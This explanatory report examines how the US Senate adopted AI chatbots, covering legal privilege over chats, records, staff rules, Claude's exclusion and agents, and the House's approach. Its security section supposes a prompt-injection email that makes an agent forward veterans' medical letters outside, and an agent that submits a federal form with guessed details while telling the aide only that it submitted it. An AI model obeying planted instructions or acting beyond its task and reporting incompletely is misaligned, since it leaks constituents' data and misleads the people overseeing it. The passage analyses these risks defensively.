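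Courts also disagree about what the clause does. In 2007, after the FBI had searched a congressman's office, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the clause can bar investigators from seeing legislative documents at all. In 2015, in a case about Representative Chaka Fattah's Gmail account, the appeals court in Philadelphia held that the clause limits the use of such documents as evidence but does not stop the government from seeing them during an investigation. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. The Philadelphia case is the closer comparison for chatbots, because an outside company, Google, held the emails.

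A law that Congress passed in 2004, 2 U.S.C. 6628, gives senators additional protection. Under it, a Senate office keeps possession of its data even when an outside company transmits, processes or stores it. The text published by FindLaw defines "Senate data" to include any electronic communication, metadata or "other information of the Senate office", which would easily cover the aide's draft.

A prosecutor who subpoenas Microsoft for a senator's data should face the objection that Microsoft does not legally possess it. The prosecutor would have to go to the senator, who can raise the Speech or Debate Clause. No court order can stop Microsoft from telling the senator's office about the demand. The law also requires courts to quash or modify a demand for Senate data in some circumstances, if the office or its provider objects promptly.

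Congress wrote this law long before chatbots. It covers companies that provide an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service". A federal privacy law defines the second term as storing or processing data for the public over a network. That seems to describe a cloud-based chatbot, but courts do not appear to have ruled on whether it does.

The section on quashing demands applies less clearly to the chatbots, because it covers a provider that a Senate office has "directly commissioned or used", and the SAA buys the licenses rather than the individual offices. The law treats a provider that offices use through the SAA as the SAA's agent. Under the law, such an agent does not possess the data and may warn the office about a demand, but the office has no express right to have the demand quashed. A senator's lawyer could argue that the aide uses ChatGPT directly, or that OpenAI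 cannot hand over what it does not possess. Both arguments seem reasonable, but neither is certain to succeed.

The law also requires the SAA, in consultation with the Senate Legal Counsel, to tell offices that use outside providers how this could affect their privileges. The SAA has not published any such advice about chatbots, though it may have written some.

Congress briefly made the law much stronger. Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, had obtained phone records of several Republican senators. In November 2025, senators added a section to the bill that ended the government shutdown. The section required notice to the Senate about disclosures of its data and let senators sue over them. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who opposed it, said the payment could be $500,000 for every phone record. In December, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-16*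 (Sewell, 2025) proposed repealing the section and restoring the earlier text.

The House voted 427 to 0 on January 22, 2026 to attach a repeal to a spending package, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). The repeal became law in early February, according to *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. PolicyRisk's later summary of the statute matches the older text and includes no right to damages. The original protections, without the November additions, were therefore in force when the Senate approved the chatbots.

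Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sued Jack Smith in federal court on September 30, 2026, alleging that the prosecution had unconstitutionally collected her phone records as a member of Congress. A ruling could clarify how far the Constitution protects a senator's records when a company holds them. Chats would have a stronger claim to protection than phone records, which generally show who called whom but not what they said.

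A user who deletes a chat cannot always count on the company to erase it, because a court can order the company to keep it. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case, unrelated to Congress, brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI said the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. The court later told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

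In February 2026 another federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a defendant in a fraud case could not use attorney-client privilege to keep his exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from prosecutors. His reasons included that Claude was not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The Senate's contracts presumably provide more confidentiality than a consumer policy does, and protection under the Speech or Debate Clause depends mainly on whether the work was legislative, not on whether it was secret. But a Senate counsel who tries out a legal argument on a private account might be unable to claim attorney-client privilege for the exchange.

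### What reaches the archives

The federal law that makes agencies preserve their records does not cover the Senate, which has its own rules. Committee records belong to the Senate. At the end of each two-year Congress, committees send the National Archives the records they no longer need. Most of these open to researchers after 20 years, and sensitive ones, such as investigative files, open after 50. The papers of a senator's personal office belong to the senator, who may donate them to a university, close them for decades or throw them away. Congress passed a nonbinding resolution in 2008 urging members to preserve their papers.

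A summary in a committee's hearing file is clearly a committee record. The Senate has not published an answer on whether the chat that produced it is also a record, or is more like the scrap paper an aide would once have thrown out. The chat could be more revealing to a historian than the summary, since it would show what the aide asked for and what the aide changed.

Without a rule, the software's settings may determine how long chats are kept. Google's default is 18 months, so a committee aide's Gemini chat from January 2027 would be deleted in July 2028, about six months before that Congress ends and the committee packs up its files. By default, ChatGPT Enterprise would keep the same chat until the aide deleted it.

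## What may staff use the tools for, and who enforces the limits?

Before using a chatbot for a task, a Senate aide has to consider the Senate's AI policy, any rules their senator or committee chair has made and, for classified material, a separate set of protocols. The Senate has not published its policy, and some senators have never written down their rules.

### The Senate-wide rules

Only two limits in the Senate's AI policy are public. The policy advises users not to enter personally identifiable information, such as a constituent's name or Social Security number, or information about physical security. Both limits come from the POPVOX Foundation's review of the policy, which The New York Times reported in March. The Washington Post obtained a copy of the policy for its August 2026 investigation and described what House guidance prohibits, but did not list the Senate's prohibitions.

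Neither POPVOX nor the Times explained whether an aide who ignored the advice would be breaking a rule. The advice also seems to conflict with the March approval, because the CIO cleared three tools for "Senate data", which would seem to include a constituent's file. The policy is five months older than the approval, so the advice may have been meant only for less secure tools, or it may apply to every tool, however secure. The second reading is more likely, since the Times described the advice as current after the memo came out, but an aide could reasonably be confused.

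The Senate Rules Committee's public *Internet Services and Technology Resources Usage Rules* (2015) also apply, though they do not mention AI. They cover software that the Senate provides or leases, which would include the licensed chatbots. Staff may use such software only for official business, apart from a trivial amount of personal use. They may not use it for campaigning, fundraising or commerce, or to accuse another senator of conduct or motives "unworthy or unbecoming a Senator". An aide may therefore ask ChatGPT Enterprise to explain a tax bill but not to write a fundraising email. Read literally, the rules also bar the aide from asking it for a post that calls a rival senator corrupt.

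The Sergeant at Arms writes the security guidelines, but the same rules give each office "sole responsibility" for complying with them, so each senator has to make sure that aides follow them.

### What senators have told their aides

Both chambers encourage offices to write their own AI policies, according to the Post. The CIO did not make a policy a condition of access in the March memo, and every Senate employee got Copilot Chat at once.

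Some senators' offices prohibit AI outright, while others are writing handbooks for their staff, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, from April 2026. In 2024, FedScoop also found that some offices' policies were much more developed than others.

Business Insider spoke to nearly a dozen lawmakers in December 2025 for *Lawmakers are beginning to grapple with how their staff use AI*. Many had only informal expectations about staff use or had not considered the question. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had not officially banned AI but discouraged it in general and said his office did not use it to write anything. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, saw no more need for an AI policy than for one on using Google, but expected staff to verify AI's output. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, was content for aides to use AI as long as their work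 stayed good, but planned to tell constituents that his office's letters to them were not AI-generated.

An aide who moved from Warren's office to Hawley's would keep the same job title and free license, but could no longer use the licensed tool for drafting.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has tightened her office's rules on AI. In April, she told NOTUS that her aides should use their best discretion and that each was "personally responsible" for any information they gave her. By August, she and her staff had written a fuller policy. Aides must now take AI training. They may use AI to improve and speed up their work, but not to generate final products such as floor speeches or public remarks. They may not upload anything containing personal information about constituents or the senator. The office also carries out unannounced spot checks.

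Slotkin told the Post that she did not want to prohibit the newest tools, but "didn't want absolute schlock showing up in my memos". Her April rule already made aides answer for bad work, but it only helps after someone notices a mistake, and it does little for a constituent whose medical history an aide has already uploaded. The ban on uploads and the spot checks are meant to prevent or catch such problems earlier.

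The ban on final products is probably the hardest part of her policy to apply. If a chatbot writes a speech and an aide changes every third sentence, somebody has to decide who wrote it. The Post's account does not include a test for this.

An office without a policy can start from POPVOX's template, *Generative AI Use Policy*, which it offers to both chambers. The template is undated but probably older than the Senate's October 2025 policy. It tells staff not to let AI replace human judgment on votes, policy positions, hiring, constituents' cases or the final editing of public material. It also bars them from entering several kinds of information:

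- personal details, including addresses, health records and immigration status
- classified material and confidential committee material
- bills that are not yet public
- internal strategy and other sensitive political information
- private email correspondence

POPVOX recommends using AI to summarize public documents, write first drafts of newsletters, create frameworks for talking points, and draft constituent reply templates that contain no personal details. Staff sign the policy and must report suspected misuse.

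POPVOX's template is looser than Slotkin's policy, since it only "strongly" encourages training and doesn't mention spot checks. But it is much stricter than the March memo about what information staff can enter. The CIO recommended Copilot for briefing material and talking points, and much of that work involves internal strategy or an unreleased bill, so an office that adopted the template unchanged would give up much of what the CIO had just approved. POPVOX tells offices to adapt the template and to check the SAA's latest guidance first.

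### Four tasks for one aide

A hypothetical aide to a senator on the Armed Services Committee has a security clearance, also covers veterans' benefits, and has four tasks to finish by Friday.

**Summarizing a public report.** A senator asks an aide for a two-page memo on a long, published Government Accountability Office study of delays in veterans' claims. No known Senate rule prevents the aide from giving the study to a chatbot. The study contains nothing private, and the CIO listed "summarizing information" among Copilot's uses in the memo text that 404 Media published. But the senator may have banned chatbots altogether. In an office like Slotkin's, the aide would be allowed to use a summary to find the important pages, but might not be allowed to submit it as the finished memo.

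It is unknown whether the current Senate policy requires the aide to check the summary against the study, as the CIO's 2023 notice did. The aide should check it anyway, since the senator may repeat a wrong figure at a hearing.

An aide may need to draft talking points from an unreleased bill that the senator will introduce next week. The March approval seems to cover the draft bill, because the CIO cleared all three tools for official Senate data and recommended Copilot for talking points. Under POPVOX's template, however, the aide could not upload the text.

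That restriction has a precedent in 2023 House guidance, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency*. The guidance told offices to treat anything they shared with an AI tool as a public release and warned that a tool given a draft bill might later repeat parts of it to the public. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google now promise not to train their models on business customers' text by default, so this danger is much smaller with the approved products. The office may still have good reason for caution, because the chatbot keeps a copy of the draft and a cosponsor may not want it there.

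If the office forbids the upload, the aide can describe the bill in general terms and ask for an outline. The outline will probably be generic, and Kaine told Business Insider he would challenge an aide over "bland talking points rather than real thought." The Senate has not made public whether its policy has a special rule for unreleased bills.

Suppose a veteran writes to a senator's office that the Department of Veterans Affairs has rejected a disability claim, and gives a name, a claim number and a diagnosis. Given the Senate's advice on personally identifiable information, the aide should not paste the letter into the tool, but could ask it for a general explanation of how appeals work, or for a template reply, and then add the veteran's details by hand.

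Deleting the name from the letter may not be enough, because a reader could still identify a small town's only veteran with a rare injury from the other details. POPVOX's template addresses this by telling staff to use general examples rather than specific cases.

The office's rules matter here. Slotkin's policy bans what the Senate only advises against. Kaine's office promises that its letters are not AI-generated, so an aide there would have to be careful even about using a chatbot to draft a template reply. In an office with no policy, the aide would have only the Senate's advice, and it is unclear whether that advice binds anyone. The aide would also have to decide whether the claim deserves the senator's help, a decision that POPVOX's template reserves for people.

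The senator's preferences hardly matter when an aide is preparing a classified hearing. Committee aides with clearances work under strict protocols, as the Times noted, and the March memo did not change them. Staff normally read classified documents in secure rooms and work on them only on systems approved for classified material. The three chatbots run on ordinary commercial or government clouds, and even FedRAMP authorization covers only unclassified information. The aide therefore cannot upload a classified briefing or type out a paragraph of it from memory. Nor can the aide ask for a summary that leaves out the secret parts, because the chatbot would have to receive those parts first.

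The aide could probably use a chatbot for unclassified preparation, such as collecting a witness's past public testimony. But a series of questions can reveal what the committee is interested in, as the CIO warned in 2023. A committee chair could forbid such research or limit it to certain tools. It is not public whether the SAA has given committees further guidance.

### Who would notice a violation?

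Most of the staff the Post interviewed said they did not know the rules. One Republican aide knew that constituent data was off limits but was unsure what else was forbidden. Nobody the Post asked knew of an aide the House or Senate had formally disciplined for breaking the rules.

This is the best evidence available, but the Post did not choose the more than two dozen lawmakers and staff it interviewed across both chambers at random, and it did not report separate results for the Senate. The bluntest account, of a "free-for-all" in one office, came from a former House aide. There is no particular reason to think Senate staff know their rules better than House staff do, since the Senate policy is newer and the memo that announced the tools hardly mentions it.

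The lack of known punishments is more likely to mean that few people are looking for violations than that violations are rare. They are unlikely to be rare if most staff don't know what a violation is. The Post found that detection depends largely on aides reporting a colleague or themselves. An aide who has pasted a veteran's letter into ChatGPT and seen nothing bad happen has little reason to do either.

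Some discipline is also informal. One Republican press secretary told the Post that she and her assistant had "a very robust conversation" after she discovered that the assistant had used AI against office policy. Conversations like that may well be the most common kind of enforcement, and no central record would include them.

The SAA could do more to enforce the limits. Its administrators can presumably read Copilot chats, and software could search them for Social Security numbers. The SAA has not said whether it does either, and its spokesperson did not respond to the Post. Such searches would worry senators, who may not want an officer chosen by the majority party to read their aides' drafts. The searches would also miss whatever aides type into private accounts.

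Penalties are just as unclear. According to the Post, an aide could in theory lose access to AI tools or face suspension, dismissal, a fine or even prison. But the Post lists these penalties after describing House guidance, so they may not match the Senate policy. Under Rule 29 of the Senate's standing rules, however, an employee who discloses the Senate's secret or confidential business, including that of its committees, can be dismissed and punished for contempt. No known decision settles whether giving confidential text to an approved chatbot counts as disclosing it. That would be hard to argue when the Senate itself supplied the chatbot, but much easier if the aide had used a personal account.

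Senators hire and fire their own aides, so they hold the real power over everyday violations. Slotkin's spot checks are the only publicly known case of a senator's office regularly looking for misuse, and she has not explained how they work. Her office could catch an upload of personal information if it reads aides' prompts, but it would mainly catch bad writing if it reviews only finished memos.

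### Should each senator decide?

The technology offices in both chambers deliberately leave most of these choices to members, and there are good arguments for this. Voters hold senators responsible for a bad letter or speech, whoever drafted it, so senators have reason to care about quality, and they have the authority to demand it. Their needs also differ. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, has used AI to analyze the many funding requests he receives from nonprofits, while a member of the Intelligence Committee may reasonably want to use it less. A rule strict enough for the second office would hinder the first. Warren's comparison with Google also supports leaving the choice to members. Senate offices have long expected aides to check what they find online, and a detailed new code may add little to that duty.

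But the argument is much stronger for writing than for data. A senator who lets a chatbot draft speeches risks their own reputation, while letting caseworkers upload medical records puts constituents at risk, who had no say in it and probably don't know. A veteran who writes to both of their state's senators for help could have one office protect their diagnosis and the other paste it into a chatbot.

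Offices also share documents. If one senator forbids aides to upload unreleased bills but a co-sponsor allows it, the ban no longer protects a draft once it has been emailed to the co-sponsor's office.

Competition may also push offices toward looser rules. A Republican press secretary whose office limits AI complained to the Post that other offices had an unfair advantage and that hers "could churn out so many op-eds" with fewer restrictions.

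Common training is easier to justify, because it takes no decision away from a senator. The technology offices have provided little of it, and Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX told AEI in June 2026 that some aides had still never written a prompt. POPVOX trains one office at a time because staff are often reluctant to ask basic questions at a large briefing. Each session starts with the chamber's rules and then the office's own. If the office has none, the chief of staff can use the session to discuss what they should be. POPVOX's newsletter Keeping Pace suggests that aides take the lead in helping to write them.

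Wilson's organization provides this training, so she has some interest in finding a shortage of it. But the Post's interviews also suggest a shortage, and its reporters had no training to offer. The CIO's March memo did link to a Copilot course, but a course on operating Copilot may be of little use to a caseworker who wants to know whether a diagnosis without a name is personal information.

It would be most sensible for the Senate to set firm common rules about what staff may enter into chatbots, teach those rules to everyone, and let each senator decide what staff may use chatbots to write. The SAA already does part of this by deciding which tools may receive Senate data. It would mainly have to clarify whether its advice on personal information is binding and whether it applies to all three chatbots.

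Common rules can, however, stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. The 2023 warning about draft bills made sense for public chatbots that might learn from what users typed, but it makes less sense for products whose makers promise not to train on it. An office can change its own outdated ban in an afternoon, but if the ban were in the Senate policy, every office would have to wait for the SAA to revise it.

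## Why were Claude and AI agents left out?

In the March memo, the CIO approved neither Anthropic's Claude nor any AI agent, and did not explain either omission. The two omissions need separate explanations because Claude does much the same work as the three approved chatbots, and the SAA could approve it as a chatbot while excluding every agent, including Anthropic's own.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration

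Ten days before the memo, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the dispute was over a contract Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, which made Claude the first of the most advanced AI models approved for classified government networks. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, although it denied planning to use Claude for either purpose.

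In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, he had told the company that if it didn't accept, he might designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to designate it essential to national security.

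Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts that Trump and Hegseth both responded on social media that day. Trump's order, addressed to "EVERY Federal Agency", allowed six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he made a formal determination on March 3 under a section of federal procurement law. TechRadar reported that the State, Treasury and Health departments dropped Claude, and that the Health Department steered its employees to ChatGPT or Gemini.

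Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, and it got opposite results. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company and temporarily stopped the administration from enforcing its ban on Claude, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

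The final rulings split the same way. In August the San Francisco court found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review. Axios had predicted in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government would appeal the August decision, so the September ruling probably did not end the dispute.

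### How much the dispute explains

None of this prevented the Senate from using Claude. A president can give orders to executive agencies but not to Congress, and the designation that survived in September restricts only the military and its contractors' work for the Pentagon. The House had approved Claude before the dispute, and AEI still listed it as approved months after Trump's order. Republicans ran both chambers, so the House's administrators evidently did not think the order required them to drop Claude.

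The dispute may still have influenced the SAA. Leaving an existing approval alone is easier than granting a new one ten days after the president has denounced the company. Hegseth's statement was also much broader than the restriction the courts later considered, so in early March a technology supplier with both Senate and military customers could reasonably have hesitated to sell anyone a Claude license.

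But the evidence that the dispute influenced the SAA is mostly timing. RedState observed that Claude was missing from the Senate's list and that its maker was the only one of the companies that was suing the government. Both observations were correct, but they do not show that the lawsuit caused the omission. No Senate official has publicly given the dispute as a reason.

More direct evidence suggests that the SAA simply had not finished reviewing Claude. The Times of India's *US Senate to employees* reported in March that Claude was under evaluation, citing internal Senate IT notes. The newspaper did not reproduce the notes, and the SAA has not publicly confirmed them, so the report is far from conclusive. But it fits what is known of the process. In 2023 the CIO assessed ChatGPT and the predecessors of Gemini and Copilot, but not Claude, so Claude probably had more of the review left to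 complete. In April Hemingway told senators that more than 40 reviews of other tools were in progress, and Claude could easily be among them.

The Times of India also noted that the CIO had left out Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's absence can be explained without a dispute over surveillance and weapons. Only three products had been approved, and others may be missing only because the SAA had not yet reviewed them or nobody had asked for them.

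The Senate's existing contracts are a weaker explanation. Copilot Chat came with the Microsoft 365 subscription, which made it a cheap and obvious choice, but the SAA had to arrange Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise licenses for thousands of people. Each employee gets only one of those two, so adding Claude as another option need not have meant paying for more licenses, though it would have meant negotiating with another company and supporting another product. That extra work may be a reason to start with fewer products, but it does not explain why Claude was the one postponed.

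There is also no public sign that Claude failed a security test. Its earlier approval for classified networks makes an outright failure less likely, but that approval covered a special government installation. The SAA would presumably assess a product that runs in an ordinary commercial or government cloud.

An unfinished review is therefore the best-supported explanation. The dispute may have slowed the review or given the SAA a reason not to hurry, and the two explanations are hard to separate from outside. If the SAA had been worried only about Trump's order, that worry should have faded after March 26, when Judge Lin stopped the administration from enforcing the ban. Yet The Washington Post found in August that the Senate had still cleared only the original three chatbots, and a news report in late September gave the same list. There appears to be no public record of a later approval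 of Claude, and an approval would be hard to keep quiet because staff throughout the Senate could use the product.

### Is there a rule against agents?

On September 23, 2026, McDaniel reported on NPR that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorized to use any of the more advanced tools that senators were discussing how to regulate. These include agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can read and change files and run commands on a user's computer.

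Later accounts have blurred the difference between not being authorized and being banned. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, retold the NPR story a day later and wrote that Senate policy explicitly bars agents. As proof, Chen quoted a supposed Senate rule that an AI tool "cannot independently access internal Senate drives, shared folders, email, Teams chats" or anything else belonging to the Senate.

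The wording appears to come from the memo that 404 Media published, in which the CIO told staff that Copilot "does not search internal drives, shared folders, email, Teams chats" or other Senate resources on its own. Both list the same four items in the same order. The CIO was describing how one product works, to reassure people who might worry that it was reading their email. FedScoop quoted the sentence in March as a fact about Copilot. Somebody seems to have since turned the description into a prohibition on every tool.

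Chen's article is not reliable on this point. It describes agents as "either still under evaluation or not authorised", which is not the same as banned, and it calls Greg Casar, a member of the House, a senator.

The Senate's unpublished AI policy could still contain a separate rule, but its only two publicly known limits concern personal information and physical security. A blanket rule against tools that can search a user's files would also be hard to reconcile with the approval of Gemini, which can search Gmail and Google Drive unless an administrator turns the connection off. The SAA may well have turned it off, but it could do that in the settings without a general ban.

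Aides can't use agents on Senate data today, whether the policy forbids agents or they merely lack approval. The difference affects what the SAA must do before it can approve one. It would have to change a policy that forbids agents, but otherwise it only has to complete a review. Hemingway's testimony fits the second possibility better, since she told senators in April that her office would review agents in the coming fiscal year and did not mention any rule against approving them.

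### Regulating what one has never used

Chen reports that Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech policy group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that lawmakers often write rules for technology they have never used. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation made a similar point about chatbots in 2023.

Using a chatbot teaches people little about agents. Someone who has spent a week with an agent knows how often it asks for permission, whether it stops when told to, and how hard it is to work out afterward what it did. A law on agents would probably have to deal with all three. A drafter who has only used a chatbot might require a person to approve every step, without realizing that an agent may take hundreds of steps and that the person will soon click "yes" without reading.

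Kovacevich's argument is weaker for laws about AI in general. Chen illustrates the argument with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced on the day of the NPR report. The bill would halt the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department could set safety rules. Whether that is wise depends mostly on predictions about future systems far more capable than people, and a senator would learn little about those systems by using current agents.

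Congress also regulates drugs and nuclear reactors without its members taking the drugs or running the reactors. It holds hearings, hires experts and leaves technical details to agencies. This is a fair but incomplete answer to Kovacevich, because software is much cheaper and easier to try than a reactor. A senator could pay for an agent personally and test it at home on public documents. This would teach the senator a good deal about the technology, but much less about how it behaves in a Senate office, with a shared calendar and mail from strangers.

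### The security reply

The usual explanation is that agents are too risky to connect to the Senate's systems. A chatbot like Copilot Chat has access only to what an aide gives it and can only write an answer. An agent that handles an aide's mail must be able to read the whole mailbox and send messages from it. A mistake could expose or alter far more than one document, and the result may leave the Senate before anyone checks it.

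Senate offices are also unusually exposed to prompt injection, because they invite mail from anyone. Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to sort 200 new messages and forward the urgent ones to the right federal agency. One message contains hidden instructions to forward veterans' medical letters to an outside address. The agent can read and send the letters, so a single successful attack would be enough to leak them.

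An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. For example, an aide might ask an agent to find out why a constituent's benefit claim is stuck. Unable to open the case file, the agent might fill in the federal agency's online inquiry form with guessed details and tell the aide only that it submitted the inquiry.

The mistake might go unnoticed until the constituent complained. By then the agency might have acted on a message that appeared to come from a senator. The SAA would have trouble catching such errors because it would be monitoring other companies' agents across more than a hundred offices, each with its own ways of working.

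The security argument is weaker against agents that can only read. An agent that could search an office's files but not send, submit or delete anything couldn't file that form. It could still misread the files or reveal one aide's confidential draft to another, but those are more familiar problems.

At least as POPVOX has described them, the Senate's two tiers sort tools only by the data they may receive, so they do not address this difference. An agent that fills in a public form with guesses needs no confidential data, so limiting it to Tier 1 would not prevent the mistake. To approve agents sensibly, the SAA would also have to decide what each one may do. For example, it could let an agent search a shared folder but require an aide to send every message. Withholding a permission would be safer than telling the agent not to use it, because instructions hidden in an email might override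 the warning but could not grant the permission.

The Senate could address much of Kovacevich's objection without connecting an agent to real mailboxes. In 2023 it let staff try chatbots for research and evaluation before approving them for official work. It could do the same with agents in a mock senator's office with fictional constituents and no access to the live internet. Aides who write technology bills could then see how agents fail, and the SAA would learn something for its own review.

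### The review planned for fiscal 2027

Hemingway told senators that in fiscal 2027 the SAA would review agents that can perform tasks "for users across existing platforms". She probably meant agent features that companies are adding to products the Senate already has, such as Microsoft 365. If so, the review may not cover separate products like Claude Code, which could give Microsoft, Google and OpenAI a considerable head start.

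The fiscal year began on October 1, eight days after NPR's report, so the lack of any approved agent in September did not mean the SAA was behind its plan. Hemingway promised a review but set no deadline and did not commit to approving anything. The SAA does not appear to have announced a result by early December.

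## How do the House and other legislatures differ?

The House of Representatives let its staff use a chatbot six months before the Senate did, but it approved fewer products. The chief administrative officer (CAO), who runs the House's technology and other support services, reviewed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Clocker (2024) testified for the CAO's office that the House Administration Committee, a panel of members that oversees the CAO, approved only ChatGPT Plus. The committee approved it for limited use in June 2023, after the CAO had secured changes to OpenAI's terms. That December, the Senate's CIO cleared chatbots from all three companies for research. The Senate relied more than the House on its users to be careful, and gave staff a list of precautions.

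The House gave licenses to 200 staffers on condition that they share what they learned. The staffers supplied more than 200 examples of use, which informed the later rules, according to the Committee on House Administration's final AI report for the 2023–2024 Congress. Participants came from over 120 offices, according to a U.S. House of Representatives (2024) planning document. The guidance at the time, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, barred offices from giving AI tools internal or sensitive documents, including drafts of bills, speeches and press releases.

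### From a ban on Copilot to 6,000 licenses

In March 2024 the CAO banned House staff from using Microsoft Copilot, the new name for Bing Chat and related products. The CAO thought Copilot might leak House data to cloud services that the House had not approved, according to Sumability's *House Bans Congressional Use of Microsoft AI Tool Copilot*, a summary of the news coverage. The ban changed less than it seemed to, since Clocker had told the committee in January that the House had not yet approved Copilot. Microsoft acknowledged that government users needed more security and promised a version that would meet federal requirements.

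Eighteen months later the House adopted Copilot. Technical staff began testing it in June 2025, and Speaker Mike Johnson announced the rollout on September 17, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The House would have up to 6,000 licenses for a year, with early adopters and leadership staff getting them first. Other offices could sign up from January 2026. The Washington Post reported that by August staff were using roughly half the licenses and the House had extended the deal.

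Half is not necessarily a bad result after seven months, especially as some aides already had ChatGPT or Claude. But the SAA promised every Senate employee a license, so a similar result in the Senate could leave it paying for many that nobody uses.

The House also bought licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a more powerful version than the one the Senate approved. It can search a user's email and files, so House offices are more exposed to attacks like EchoLeak.

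The date of Claude's approval is less clear. In September 2025 Johnson's office told Axios that the House was evaluating Claude Enterprise, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise. By April 28, 2026, the CAO had "conditionally approved" Claude Pro, along with Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT Pro, according to a POPVOX Foundation review that Roll Call cited. The House has not published the conditions. Claude Pro is a subscription for individuals, so the House could have approved it while still evaluating Claude Enterprise.

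ChatGPT Pro is also a plan for individuals, whereas OpenAI's promise not to train on customers' text by default covers its business products. The terms the House negotiated in 2023 may provide the same protection, but they are not public either. The Senate's choice of ChatGPT Enterprise looks safer on this point.

### What the House policy allows

House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8) sets the current House rules. It took effect on August 28, 2024, according to ExecutiveGov, and the House announced it on September 19 in the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). Officials cleared ChatGPT Pro for House devices the same month, NOTUS reported.

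HITPOL 8 sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. Staff may generally use approved tools for internal work that involves nothing sensitive, such as summarizing a public report. They need a manager's approval to use AI for constituent letters and talking points, which the member will sign or say. They may not create deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, or give a chatbot constituents' personal data. According to the Post, the current guidance also forbids using AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation, so an aide may have a chatbot draft an amendment, but a person must finish it.

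The ban on deepfakes seems to depend on consent. The committee described it as a ban on generating such images and using them "without the owner's permission". In July 2024 Representative Jennifer Wexton, whose illness had weakened her speech, announced that she was using an AI model of her earlier voice. Assistive technology like this is one of the uses the House can approve quickly.

The Senate's two tiers, by contrast, sort tools by the data they may receive and let each senator decide which tasks to use them for. The House method addresses some problems that data tiers miss, since even a secure chatbot may give bad advice about which intern to fire. But a rule about tasks works only if aides know it and managers take their approvals seriously, and the Post's interviews suggest that many aides don't.

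The ban on personal data is also hard to reconcile with the House's main purchase, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an aide's mailbox. An aide who never types a constituent's name into Copilot may still have hundreds of constituents' letters in that mailbox. The House could exclude certain mailboxes from Copilot's searches, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

HITPOL 8 involves elected members more directly than the Senate's process does. Any House employee can propose a tool. The CAO reviews it for a particular use and then sends it to the House Administration Committee for approval, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024). The committee planned to review the whole policy every year.

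In 2023 the committee found that vendors were adding AI to software the House already used, so staff could be using AI without opening a chatbot. It responded by paying more attention to purchasing, and HITPOL 8 became part of the discussion before every major software purchase. The SAA scheduled its own evaluation of such features for fiscal 2027.

### Copilot's refusal to criticize politicians

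According to a response that a staffer showed the Post, the House's Copilot will not write anything that "criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups". The Post describes this as a built-in guardrail. But POPVOX Foundation staff, commenting on Decker's essay *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, had heard from aides that filters "occasionally" block outputs flagged as political. The filter may be inconsistent, or it may depend heavily on how an aide words the request.

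Neither the House nor Microsoft appears to have explained the restriction publicly. The House may have wanted to keep a publicly funded tool out of election campaigns. Or Microsoft may have set the limit for its customers in general, since few companies or agencies want their employees using office software to attack a party. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the restriction covers far more than campaigning, and a legislature that designed its own filter would presumably have left room for members to disagree with each other.

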